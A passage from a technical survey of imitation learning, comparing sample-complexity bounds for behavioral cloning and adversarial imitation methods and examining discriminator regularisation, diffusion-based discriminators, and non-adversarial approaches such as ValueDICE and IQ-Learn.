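In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) re-examined the supposed disadvantage of cloning on long tasks. They proved that the number of demonstrations cloning needs with the usual log loss does not depend explicitly on the task length H. For a deterministic expert, the number is about log|Π|/ε, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. For a stochastic expert, it is about σE² log|Π|/ε², where σE² is the variance of the expert's return.

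The horizon can still affect the error through |Π|. If the learner has a separate policy for every step, it has H|S| actions to learn, and log|Π| equals H|S| log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. This restores the quadratic growth that Rajaraman's group found. If the learner uses the same policy at every step, each demonstration supplies H examples of that policy. The error rate per step then falls as 1/(NH), which cancels one of the two factors of H.

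Foster's result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study learners that cannot, for example because their network is much smaller than the expert's. They let the learner query the expert for actions in the states the learner reaches. The learner then only has to represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected return after each action. Without such queries or stronger assumptions, the number of demonstrations must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class.

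Adversarial imitation interacts with the environment but does not query the expert, so this benefit does not carry over directly. Viano and colleagues also prove that being able to represent the true reward is not enough when episodes have more than one step. The main adversarial bounds assume more, about either value functions or the dynamics.

### Why unknown dynamics call for optimism

A learner that does not know the dynamics has to discover how to reach the states the expert visits. Suppose it faces two doors. Going left has earned 0.3 under the current reward. It has never gone right, and it estimates the value of doing so at 0. It will keep going left, even if the right door leads to the expert's usual route and a return of 0.9.

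Optimism avoids this trap by giving every untried option the highest value consistent with the data. The learner tries the right-hand door, and either earns a high return or collects data that lower the door's estimated value. Old data remain useful here because a stored transition is still valid evidence about the dynamics, even if it doesn't reflect the current policy's visits.

Because the reward changes during training, exploration aimed at one reward may miss states that matter under the next. MB-TAIL, which Xu, Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore first explores without a reward until its model of the dynamics can evaluate every policy under every reward. It then imitates the expert inside the model. For finite problems with a deterministic expert, it needs about √H|S|/ε demonstrations, as Mimic-MD does, and H|S|²|A|/ε² episodes of interaction.

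Two other methods, OGAIL and BRIG, replace the table of states with d known features. OGAIL assumes the dynamics are a weighted sum of known models, while BRIG assumes rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. Both encourage exploration with bonuses calculated from covariance matrices, which are hard to adapt to neural networks.

### OPT-AIL

In *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid explicit bonuses. They write the imitation gap as the sum of a reward error, which is how much the learned rewards understate the true gap, and a policy error, which is the gap that remains under the learned rewards. Their method, OPT-AIL, controls each error with its own objective.

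1. Run the latest policy for one episode and store the data.
2. Choose a reward with a no-regret algorithm, which keeps the average loss over all rounds close to that of the best fixed reward. In each round the loss is the policy's return minus the expert's average return in the demonstrations.
3. Choose a value function Q that minimises its Bellman error on all the stored data, minus λ times the highest value it gives any action in the starting state.
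4. Let the next policy take the action with the highest Q in every state.

The Bellman error measures how far Q(s,a) is from the current reward plus the highest value in the next state. Random transitions leave some squared error even when Q is correct, so OPT-AIL subtracts the smallest squared error that any function in the class could achieve on the same targets. The λ term adds optimism by favouring the value function with the highest predicted return among those that fit the data about equally well.

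Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy drawn at random from all the rounds has a gap of at most ε + e_r + e_Q/λ, where e_r and e_Q are the errors left in the two optimisations. With rewards of up to 1 per step, this takes about

H² log|R|/ε² demonstrations and H⁴·d_GEC·log(|Q||R|)/ε² episodes

Here |R| and |Q| are the covering numbers of the largest reward and value classes used at any step. The coefficient d_GEC limits how often a value function that fits all past data can still mispredict the return of the next policy.

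The proof assumes that d_GEC is small and that the reward class contains the true reward. It also assumes that the value class contains the optimal value function for every reward in the reward class, and that the value class is closed under Bellman updates. Closure is demanding because enlarging the value class can break it.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues describe their demonstration bound as better than behavioral cloning's by a factor of H. The cloning bound they compare it with allows a separate policy for every step. Foster's bound for cloning with one policy shared across all steps lacks that factor, so the advantage disappears in that case.

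In the practical version, neural networks take gradient steps on the two objectives. The reward network learns, under a gradient penalty, to widen the gap between the expert's average reward and the average over all stored data. It does not estimate a density ratio. Discriminator-Actor-Critic also trains its discriminator on old data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue that this is justified because choosing the best reward against all past policies, plus a regulariser, is a standard no-regret algorithm.

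### MB-AIL

MB-AIL, from *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* by Li, Zhou and Zhang, chooses its rewards in the same way but learns a model of the dynamics. In each round it keeps every model whose likelihood on the stored data is close to the best. It then picks the model and policy that together give the highest predicted return.

Its bounds depend on how much returns vary. Let σE² be the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in the class, and let σ² be the largest for any policy. Leaving out terms that grow only as 1/ε, MB-AIL needs about

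σE² log|R|/ε² demonstrations and (1 + σ²·d_E·log|P| + σ² log|R|)/ε² episodes

where |P| measures the size of the class of models and d_E plays a role similar to d_GEC. If the expert's return has a standard deviation of 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the leading term for demonstrations is 100 log|R|, compared with 10,000 log|R| for OPT-AIL. The omitted term, log|R|/ε, is also 100 log|R| in this case. Even in a fully deterministic system the number of episodes still grows as 1/ε², because the no-regret algorithm for the reward converges slowly.

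Li, Zhou and Zhang point out that cloning is favoured when the expert is deterministic but the environment is random. Cloning then needs about log|Π|/ε demonstrations, while MB-AIL's bound still grows as 1/ε². Cloning only has to match the expert's actions, but an adversarial learner also has to estimate how often the expert reaches each state, which depends on chance. The example with 9 and 11 starting states shows the same weakness. Adversarial imitation has the advantage when the reward class is much simpler than the policy class.

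They also construct a family of hard problems in which any imitation algorithm needs at least about σE²/ε² demonstrations and σ²(log|P|)²·exp(−N)/ε² episodes. The demonstration bound matches MB-AIL's except for a factor of log|R|. They conclude from the episode bound that MB-AIL uses interactions almost optimally when demonstrations are scarce.

The second conclusion is narrow, because the factor exp(−N) is already 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 20 demonstrations. For fixed classes and a small enough ε, the lower bound on episodes is trivial for any learner that has the required σE²/ε² demonstrations. The full theorem has another term that falls more slowly with N, but it shrinks along with ε. Any lower bound on interactions has to shrink as demonstrations increase, because cloning needs no interactions if it has enough demonstrations.

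### The bounds on one scale

The bounds below are for a total reward between 0 and 1 and omit constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. OAL is online apprenticeship learning, the method of Shani and colleagues.

| Method | Setting | Demonstrations | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | finite states | H\|S\|/ε | 0 |
| Cloning | deterministic expert | log\|Π\|/ε | 0 |
| Cloning | random expert | σE² log\|Π\|/ε² | 0 |
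| Mimic-MD | finite states, known dynamics | √H\|S\|/ε | 0 |
| TV-AIL | finite states, worst case | \|S\|/ε² | no bound given |
| TV-AIL | mistakes lead to a bad state | \|S\|/(H²ε²) | no bound given |
| OAL | finite states | \|S\|/ε² | H²\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² |
| MB-TAIL | finite states, deterministic expert | √H\|S\|/ε | H\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² |
| OGAIL | mixture of d known models | Hd²/ε² | H²d³/ε² |
| BRIG | d linear features | d/ε² | H²d³/ε² |
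| OPT-AIL | general classes | log\|R\|/ε² | H²·d_GEC·log(\|Q\|\|R\|)/ε² |
| MB-AIL | general classes, learned model | σE² log\|R\|/ε² | (1 + σ²·d_E·log\|P\| + σ² log\|R\|)/ε² |

For TV-AIL with bad states, one demonstration is enough once ε exceeds about 1/H.

The table's example has 100 states, 4 actions and a deterministic expert. With d = |S||A| = 400, OPT-AIL's bound for linear features gives d/ε² demonstrations and H³d²/ε² episodes. Each cell lists demonstrations, then episodes.

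| Method | H = 100, ε = 0.1 | H = 400, ε = 0.1 | H = 100, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, a policy for each step | 100,000; 0 | 400,000; 0 | 1,000,000; 0 |
| Cloning, one policy for all steps | 1,400; 0 | 1,400; 0 | 14,000; 0 |
| MB-TAIL | 10,000; 4 × 10⁸ | 20,000; 2 × 10⁹ | 100,000; 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| OAL | 10,000; 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10,000; 6 × 10¹¹ | 1,000,000; 4 × 10¹² |
| OPT-AIL | 40,000; 2 × 10¹³ | 40,000; 1 × 10¹⁵ | 4,000,000; 2 × 10¹⁵ |

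The absolute numbers are unreliable because the constants are missing, but how they change with the horizon and ε is informative. Quadrupling the horizon quadruples the number of demonstrations needed for cloning with a separate policy for each step, doubles it for MB-TAIL, and leaves it unchanged for OAL and OPT-AIL. When ε is cut to a tenth, OAL and OPT-AIL need 100 times as many demonstrations, and OAL loses its advantage over cloning with a separate policy for each step. OPT-AIL also needs by far the most episodes, because its bound covers much more general problems.

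Cloning has the smallest bound in every column when the expert follows the same rule at every step and the learner knows this (second row). The three adversarial bounds allow the expert's rule to change from step to step, so the first row is the fairer comparison for them.

### Faster rates and a better starting point

Zhou and colleagues reduce the required numbers of demonstrations and interactions to order 1/ε, even for a stochastic expert. Their algorithm penalises large rewards with a quadratic term of strength α, and penalises the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy with strength τ. Both penalties add curvature to the objective, which makes it less sensitive to sampling noise.

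This bound applies to the regularised objective. For rewards between −1 and 1 per step, the ordinary imitation gap can exceed the regularised one by up to αH/2 + τ·K_E, where K_E is the expert's total KL divergence from the reference policy. For the ordinary gap to be small, α must shrink with ε, and so must τ unless the reference policy is close to the expert. The fast rate holds only for fixed α and τ, so it does not give a 1/ε bound on the ordinary gap.

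Pretraining is another way to save interactions. The 2026 analysis by Xu, Chen and colleagues starts from a cloned policy and a random reward. With rewards of up to 1 per step, and without constants and logarithms, the gap after K rounds is at most

E₁/K + H√(|S||A|/N) + H²√(|S||A|/(KN))

The first term is the error from the initial reward. E₁ is the difference between the expert's margin over the cloned policy under the true reward and its margin under the initial reward, and it is at most 2H. Xu, Chen and colleagues identify this term as the bottleneck early in training. But in their formula it can exceed the last term only if K is below about 4N/(H²|S||A|). With 10 states, 2 actions and 100 steps, that requires more than 50,000 demonstrations even in the first round. The bound is therefore weak evidence for their diagnosis, although it fits the experiments in which cloned policies deteriorated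 soon after adversarial training began.

Their remedy uses the logarithm of the cloned policy's action probabilities as the initial reward. If the expert maximises the true reward plus an entropy bonus, then

log πE(a|s) = r(s,a) + (average of V at the next state) − V(s)

where V is the expert's long-run value, including the bonus. Over an episode the V terms cancel, except for the value of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. This reward therefore gives the same difference in return between any two policies as the true reward does. One run of cloning supplies both the initial policy and an approximation to this reward.

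### What the bounds imply about stability

Most of these bounds are polynomial, meaning the data requirement grows as a power of quantities such as H and 1/ε. If the assumptions hold, neither exploration nor the distance between expert and policy can make it grow exponentially. But a polynomial bound does not imply stable training.

The guarantees for OPT-AIL and MB-AIL apply to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, so they also hold if training oscillates forever. OPT-AIL can depend on this oscillation. Each of its policies always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so in the two-action example each policy goes only left or only right, and the random draw can match the expert's 80/20 split only if training keeps switching between them. Keeping only the last policy gives a worst-case gap of 0.2 or 0.8, however many rounds training has run.

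Training the reward network and critic is another source of instability, which the theorem covers only through the errors e_r and e_Q. It adds these errors to the gap without showing that gradient descent on neural networks can make them small. If the critic lagged behind the reward, or the reward network didn't converge, the errors would increase but the theorem would still hold.

### Results with neural networks

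Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks with 1, 4, 7 or 10 demonstrations, 500,000 interactions and five seeds. OPT-AIL matched or beat behavioral cloning and four other methods on every task. With one demonstration, it was the only method to reach or approach the expert's return on Finger Spin, Walker Run and Hopper Hop.

The theorem does not explain that success, because with a single demonstration its bound exceeds the largest possible gap for any reward class of realistic size. The comparison left out both GAIL and Discriminator-Actor-Critic, so it does not test whether avoiding density ratios helped.

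Li, Zhou and Zhang did include GAIL when they tested MB-AIL, with 64 demonstrations and three seeds per task:

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 ± 43 | 3,212 ± 38 | 3,439 ± 21 | 3,451 ± 16 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 ± 97 | 3,777 ± 64 | 4,238 ± 39 | 4,170 ± 48 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 ± 24 | 1,614 ± 118 | 2,014 ± 342 | 5,816 ± 15 |

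MB-AIL's large advantage is on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon's GAIL matched the expert on a humanoid task, so the low GAIL score here may be due to a smaller interaction budget or different tuning rather than a limit of the method. MB-AIL reached its best performance after about 60,000 steps on Hopper, 120,000 on Walker2d and 90,000 on Humanoid. OPT-AIL took 210,000, 320,000 and 220,000 steps on the same tasks. OPT-AIL's best return on Humanoid was only about a third of the expert's, so the step counts there are for policies of different quality.

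Li, Zhou and Zhang also varied network size to test whether rewards are simpler to represent than policies. Narrowing the reward network from 256 to 128 units lowered the return only from 4,170 to 4,110, while narrowing the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units lowered it to 705. This fits their argument, but a smaller policy network may also be harder to train, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

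## Regularising the discriminator

The bounds on data assume that the learner can train its reward and value networks accurately. This is hard when the discriminator's output changes abruptly between similar state-action pairs. Most implementations therefore regularise the discriminator, usually by limiting how sharply its output can change.

### How a sharp discriminator harms the policy

Suppose the expert sets a motor to 0.1 and the policy sets it to 0, both with added normal noise of standard deviation σ. The true logit is linear in the action, with slope 0.1/σ², and crosses zero at 0.05. The slope of GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is D times the slope of the logit.

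| σ | Logit slope | Reward slope at the policy's action (0) | Halfway (0.05) | At the expert's action (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.8 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 500 | 1,000 |

When both are nearly deterministic, the reward is flat around the policy's own action and extremely steep near the expert's. A stochastic method such as PPO is less exposed to this, because it compares the rewards of sampled actions and never uses the slope. TD3 and its predecessor DDPG do use a slope, that of the critic Q. Their gradient for a deterministic policy μ(s) with weights θ is

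average of ∇θ μ(s) · ∇a Q(s,a), evaluated at a = μ(s)

If the reward jumps between nearby actions, a critic that fits it well has a very large slope ∇a Q at the jump and almost none elsewhere.

A discriminator can be sharp even where the true density ratio is not, because it can memorise the demonstrations. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) describes how narrow peaks in the reward around the demonstrated pairs become peaks in the critic, which the policy then overfits to. Summing rewards over many steps dilutes an isolated peak, but off-policy critics usually learn from one reward at a time, which dilutes it much less.

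### Gradient explosion in deterministic policies

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared three deterministic versions of GAIL with two stochastic ones on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, using 11 random seeds. All three deterministic ones failed in some runs, typically early in training and without recovering. The stochastic versions always converged, but took about ten times as long and tended to reach lower returns. On Walker2d, the policy gradients of SD3, a more recent relative of TD3, exploded in 4 of 11 runs. With so few runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 11 and 69 per cent.

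To explain the difference, they treat a deterministic policy as the limit of a normal distribution with mean h(s) and a standard deviation σ that shrinks to zero. The gradient of the log-probability of an action a with respect to the mean is

(a − h(s))/σ²

If the expert's action differs from h(s), this expression grows without limit as σ shrinks but stays bounded if σ is fixed. They conclude that the probability of an exploding gradient is at least the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's. A corollary extends the result to imperfect discriminators.

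The argument leaves out a factor in the theorem's gradient formula. This factor is π(a|s), the policy's probability density at the expert's action, and it shrinks far faster than 1/σ² grows. With a difference of 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the expression above is 1,000, but the density is about 8 × 10⁻²¹. According to the formula, the gradient for a fixed difference therefore vanishes as σ shrinks. The steep reward in the table is a more convincing explanation, because it affects exactly the methods that differentiate the critic.

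The experiments connect the failures to the discriminator. Its output came very close to 1 in several deterministic runs but never reached 1 in the stochastic ones. This doesn't show whether the extreme outputs caused the failures or resulted from them.

The proposed remedy, CREDO, caps the reward at 5, which affects only pairs with D above 0.993. Adding it to SD3 greatly reduced the spread between runs and the number of failures on all three tasks, and SD3 still needed only about a tenth as much data as PPO. The cap does not limit the reward's slope below 5. In the example with σ = 0.01, the slope is still about 993 just below the cap and drops to zero above it. CREDO may work mainly by limiting the critic's targets, which cannot exceed 500 at γ = 0.99.

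Wang, Zhu and colleagues also argue that AIRL's reward, the logit, is safer than GAIL's because fewer discriminator outputs push it past a given limit. At a limit of 5, however, the range of such outputs is less than 1 per cent narrower for AIRL than for GAIL, which is too little to explain a noticeable difference in stability.

### Two ways to limit the slope

A function f is k-Lipschitz if, for all inputs x and y,

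|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k · ‖x − y‖

For a differentiable function, this means the gradient's norm never exceeds k. A function is locally Lipschitz on a region if the bound holds in a neighbourhood of each point in that region.

The gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss:

λ · average of (‖∇D(x)‖ − k)²

Here x is a state-action pair, λ is the penalty strength and k is the target slope, often 1. The original version evaluates the penalty at random points on the straight lines between expert pairs and policy pairs. In the example with σ = 0.01, D has a slope of 250 halfway between the two actions but is almost perfectly flat at both ends, so a penalty evaluated only at the ends would miss the jump.

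This formula also penalises slopes below k. Blondé and colleagues tried a one-sided version that penalises only slopes above k and got similar results, which suggests that the upper limit is what matters.

Spectral normalisation builds the limit into the network. It replaces each weight matrix W with

W / ‖W‖₂

where ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. No layer can then increase the distance between two inputs, provided that the activation functions don't either, so the logit is 1-Lipschitz. This limit holds for every input, while the gradient penalty acts only at the sampled points.

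The two methods also constrain different quantities. With a 1-Lipschitz logit, the slope of GAIL's reward is at most 1. If D itself is k-Lipschitz, the slope can be as large as k/(1 − D), which is 100k at D = 0.99. Blondé and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because D should not rise far above 0.5 on the policy's own pairs. The outputs near 1 in the failed SD3 runs show that this assumption can fail. For the reward log D, the limit is k/D, which is loosest at the start of training, when D is close to zero. Blondé and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer −log(1 − D).

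### From a smooth reward to a smooth value function

Blondé and colleagues also ask how steep the value function can be when the reward is δ-Lipschitz. They assume that the environment and the policy are both deterministic. Suppose a small change in the current state-action pair can grow by at most a factor A in the next state, and the policy's next action changes by at most B times the change in that state. The whole next pair then changes by at most

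M = A√(1 + B²)

times the original change, and the pair k steps later by at most M^k times. The discounted reward at that step can therefore change by at most δ(γM)^k per unit of the original change. Adding up all future steps gives

slope of Q ≤ δ/(1 − γM), if γM < 1

The published bound is smaller, δ/√(1 − γ²C) with C = A² · max(1, B²), but its proof omits the cross terms from squared sums of gradients. A counterexample is an environment whose state s never changes and whose reward is δs. The value is then δs/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 its slope is 100δ, which equals the corrected bound but exceeds the published bound of 7.1δ.

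The discount factor γ offsets the growth of small changes. If M = 1.05 and γ = 0.9, the value function's slope is at most about 18δ, however long the episode. With γ = 0.99, it can reach about 1,200δ over 100 steps and has no limit over an infinite horizon. Blondé and colleagues call this growth "compounding variations". A lower γ prevents it but also makes the policy more short-sighted.

For a walking robot, M probably exceeds 1 in some states, since a small change in posture can decide whether the robot falls. The value function may then be steep even if the reward is very smooth. The bound also covers only the exact value function, not the critic that approximates it.

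Smoothing the critic directly was not enough to stabilise training in their experiments. TD3 adds noise to the next action in the critic's target, which they show acts roughly like a penalty on the critic's slope with respect to the action. All their off-policy runs used this noise, except those testing its removal, yet training still failed without a gradient penalty on the discriminator.

### Is the constraint necessary?

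The argument that a gradient penalty is necessary rests mainly on experiments with one off-policy algorithm, which combines DDPG with the main additions from TD3. Blondé and colleagues trained it on simulated robots for 12 or 48 hours per run, using up to 10 demonstrations and keeping every twentieth step of each. Without a gradient penalty, the agent collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation alone helped slightly. Adding random noise to the expert labels as well helped considerably, but the agent still fell far short of the expert. With the gradient penalty, the agent came close to the expert, and adding the other methods made little difference. Only the easiest task, balancing a double pendulum, showed no large gap.

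On-policy GAIL did not need the penalty. It reached its best performance sooner without the penalty on Ant and HalfCheetah, and sooner with it on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. The contrast with off-policy training fits their view that training a critic on its own estimates makes sharp rewards especially harmful.

Orsini and colleagues ran a much larger study and reached a different conclusion. Spectral normalisation was the best of seven regularisers when results were averaged over ten tasks. The gradient penalty, dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay performed about equally well, only slightly behind it. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the agent performed excellently without an explicit regulariser. Regularisation mattered more on Humanoid and the robot-hand tasks, and more with human than with synthetic demonstrations.

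The discriminator's learning rate explains much of the disagreement. Without a regulariser, the best rate was 10⁻⁶, 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude below the best rates for the agent. The same rate was best with an entropy bonus and with PUGAIL, a loss that treats the policy's data as unlabelled instead of as negative examples. Both change the loss without constraining the network. With the other regularisers, performance was not very sensitive to the rate. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low rate acts as a regulariser, presumably because the discriminator learns too slowly to memorise the demonstrations before the policy changes.

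The studies also differed in how they handled the other settings. Blondé and colleagues kept them fixed while adding and removing the penalty, so their result shows that the penalty was necessary for that configuration. In their final comparison, Orsini and colleagues chose the discriminator's learning rate and input normalisation separately for each regulariser and task, then ran 30 seeds. They showed that an unregularised discriminator can work if it is tuned well. The penalty is therefore not always necessary, but it remains useful when there is little time for tuning.

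In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, though less directly. They cite a result that dropout at rate r multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r, or by 0.25 at the 75 per cent rate that worked best for hidden units in the larger study. Smoothness could therefore still matter, but the idea becomes harder to test because most regularisers reduce slopes to some extent. A direct test would measure the discriminator's slope in runs that succeed with a low learning rate and no regulariser.

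No ranking of these methods holds across all tasks. PUGAIL did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations. In Chirra and colleagues' games, GAIL did far worse with spectral normalisation than with no regulariser.

### What smoothing does to the density ratio

A discriminator with a limited slope cannot represent a steep log density ratio, so its logit is biased even with unlimited data. For the two bell curves 20 nats apart, the true logit has a slope of 6.32 and equals 20 at the expert's mean. With the slope limited to 1, the logit there is only 3.16.

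This bias can be harmless, or even useful. With the KL-penalised policy update from earlier, each round moves the policy's mean by the slope of the logit. When the slope is limited to 1, the mean moves by 1 in each of the first six rounds. In the seventh, the true slope is below the limit, so the update closes the remaining gap exactly. The limit here acts as a maximum step size and does not change the final policy.

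The bias matters more when a task needs precision. In the motor example, a 1-Lipschitz logit can differ by at most 0.1 between the policy's action and the expert's, so GAIL's reward differs by only about 0.05. Noise in the policy's returns may hide so small a difference.

The effect also depends on the units of the inputs. Dividing the action by 0.01 turns a difference of 0.1 into 10, which allows the logit to change 100 times as much. This may be one reason Orsini and colleagues found that, on some tasks, the best regulariser depended strongly on how they normalised the discriminator's inputs.

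Smoothing also changes what the learner minimises. The Wasserstein distance is the largest gap that a 1-Lipschitz function can achieve between its average output on expert data and on policy data, and it involves no density ratio. With a slope-limited classifier, the learner minimises a compromise between this distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so proofs that assume an exact ratio no longer apply.

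*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* uses a regulariser that pulls the discriminator towards an estimated ratio instead of flattening it. For two stored datasets, one from the expert and one of mixed quality, the penalty is the average of

(D − pE/(pE + pS))²

where pE and pS are separate estimates of how likely a pair is under each dataset. The discriminator converged faster and more steadily, especially with few expert demonstrations. However, the estimate of pE comes from the same demonstrations, so it can repeat their sampling errors.

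Huang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Contrastive Imitation Learning*, train the network's representation to put expert pairs close together and policy pairs further away. A classifier only has to separate the two groups, so its internal representation can place two expert pairs further apart than an expert pair and a policy pair. The reward in their method is the cosine similarity to a random expert pair, which always lies between −1 and 1. It can still change abruptly between nearby actions if the representation does, although they found it relatively smooth in practice.

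### Diffusion models as discriminators

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to data. It predicts well on data that resemble its training set, so low prediction error can indicate expert-like behaviour. However, *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) points out that if the model is frozen, the policy may find states that give a low error but look nothing like the expert's. Diffusion-based discriminators avoid this by continuing to train against the policy.

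In Wang, Wu and colleagues' *DiffAIL* (2023), the discriminator is

D(x) = exp(−e(x))

where e(x) is the squared error in predicting the noise added to the pair x. Training lowers this error on expert pairs and raises it on policy pairs. With one demonstration and five seeds, the best returns during training were:

| Task | Expert | GAIL | DiffAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,402 | 2,916 ± 328 | 3,382 ± 143 |
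| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | 4,383 ± 62 | 5,362 ± 97 |
| Ant | 4,228 | 4,530 ± 133 | 5,143 ± 90 |
| Walker2d | 6,717 | 1,943 ± 958 | 6,292 ± 98 |

The improvement on Walker2d is very large. On HalfCheetah and Ant, where returns were above the expert's, the C-GAIL penalty brought them closer to the expert's.

Wang, Wu and colleagues then trained discriminators on four demonstrations and tested them on 36 others. DiffAIL scored 93 to 99 per cent of the new expert pairs at 0.5 or higher, compared with 82 to 91 per cent for GAIL. This suggests that DiffAIL memorises less, but the test contains no policy pairs, so a discriminator that accepted everything would get a perfect score. The correlation between learned and true returns is more informative. It was between 0.97 and 0.996 on all four tasks for DiffAIL, but 0.97, 0.54, −0.89 and 0.92 for GAIL, so on one task GAIL's learned return generally fell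 as the true return rose.

A discriminator that uses a diffusion model still needs smoothing. DiffAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), grows without limit as the prediction error approaches zero, and its training still uses a gradient penalty. DiffAIL also takes more computation because its reward averages the error over several noise levels. Ten levels gave a good balance between quality and computation, while some Walker2d runs collapsed with two.

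A related method, DRAIL, gives the diffusion model a label for "expert" or "policy" and computes

ℓ(x) = error with the policy label − error with the expert label

The logit is positive if the expert label makes the noise easier to predict. To compute a reward, DRAIL needs only one noise level and one prediction for each label. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapts DRAIL to compare pairs of successive states, so that a robot can learn from recorded motion without action labels. The paper reports that DRAIL's reward is more robust than an ordinary discriminator's and overfits less to the demonstrations.

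### Humanoid robots and language models

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) provides the most direct recent test of gradient penalties. Without a penalty, training was unstable and performance was poor. The paper also compares the original penalty with a simpler one common in motion imitation. Both worked best at a strength of 10, and the original did better overall. These results agree with the finding that regularisation matters on difficult tasks, though they again concern a single algorithm.

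Many humanoid controllers combine the penalty with a different loss. *ADP* (2026) and *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) use a least-squares loss. In *ADP*, it trains the discriminator to output 1 on reference motion and −1 on the policy's motion. The best possible output is

(ρE − ρπ)/(ρE + ρπ)

so a density ratio of 4 gives 0.6, and even an infinite ratio gives only 1. The target is therefore bounded, but it can still jump from −1 to 1 over a very short distance, which is why a slope penalty remains useful.

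A stable discriminator does not guarantee a good policy. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies that take images and instructions as input, warns that the discriminator's accuracy and the policy's success at the task can diverge.

Language models now also train against discriminators that learn alongside them. In RARO, from *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic learns to tell expert answers from the model's own, and the model learns to produce answers that the critic cannot distinguish from the expert's. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses a judge model's probability as the only reward, so the reward stays between 0 and 1.

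Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, and reinforcement learning scores whole sampled answers, so no gradient passes through the action. This removes the main way a sharp reward destabilises TD3. The closest evidence from robotics is the on-policy comparison, in which the gradient penalty helped on some tasks and slowed learning on others. RARO also uses one model as both policy and discriminator, so constraining the discriminator's weights would constrain the policy too.

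## Methods that avoid adversarial training

Regularisation limits how abruptly the discriminator's output can change, but the discriminator and policy still train against each other. Several methods try to avoid this adversarial training by removing the separate reward, the reinforcement-learning step or the classifier, though some remain more adversarial than their descriptions suggest.

### Hiding the ratio in a value function

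Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, introduced ValueDICE, which merges the discriminator and the critic into one network. It starts by writing the reverse KL divergence as a maximum over functions x(s,a):

KL(ρπ‖ρE) = max over x of { average of x under ρπ − log(average of exp(x) under ρE) }

The best x is log(ρπ/ρE) plus a constant, which is the usual logit with its sign reversed. The first average seems to need fresh data from the current policy. ValueDICE avoids this with a change of variables,

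x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ · (average of ν(s′,a′))

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. Along a trajectory, the amount subtracted at each step cancels the amount added at the next. The average of x under ρπ therefore reduces to (1 − γ) times the average of ν at the start of an episode. The objective needs only demonstrations and starting states, so the learner can train without interacting with the environment.

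The method still relies on a density ratio. At the optimum, −ν is the long-run sum of the logits, which is the critic for AIRL's reward. Merging the two networks removes the delay between discriminator and critic, but ν and the policy are still trained to move the same objective in opposite directions. Kostrikov and colleagues also kept a gradient penalty on ν.

Random dynamics also bias the estimate of the objective. The objective contains the exponential of an average over next states, but each recorded step includes only one next state. If γν(s′,a′) is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the correct factor is exp(0) = 1, but the average over single samples is 1.54, and adding demonstrations does not remove this error. Kostrikov and colleagues knew about the bias and found that ignoring it worked well enough on simulated robots, where the next state is largely predictable.

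Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) list three faults of ValueDICE in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*. Its gradients are biased, and it mixes replay data into both distributions, which changes the matching problem, although the expert's policy remains an optimum. Its change of variables also relies on an assumption that rarely holds during training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* explains that this step requires samples from a stationary state-action distribution. In that paper's tests on HalfCheetah with four kinds of demonstrations, ValueDICE was sensitive to which kind it was given and could fail to learn the expert's policy.

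### One function for both reward and policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, go further and learn a single function Q(s,a), from which they compute both the policy and the reward:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a))

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · (average of V(s′)), with V(s) = log Σa exp(Q(s,a))

Substituting these into the two-player objective leaves one quantity to maximise:

(average of φ(r) under ρE) − (1 − γ) · (average of V at the start)

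The concave function φ determines the divergence. If φ never decreases, the objective is concave in Q, so gradient ascent on a table of Q-values moves towards a global maximum, with no adversary to cause cycling.

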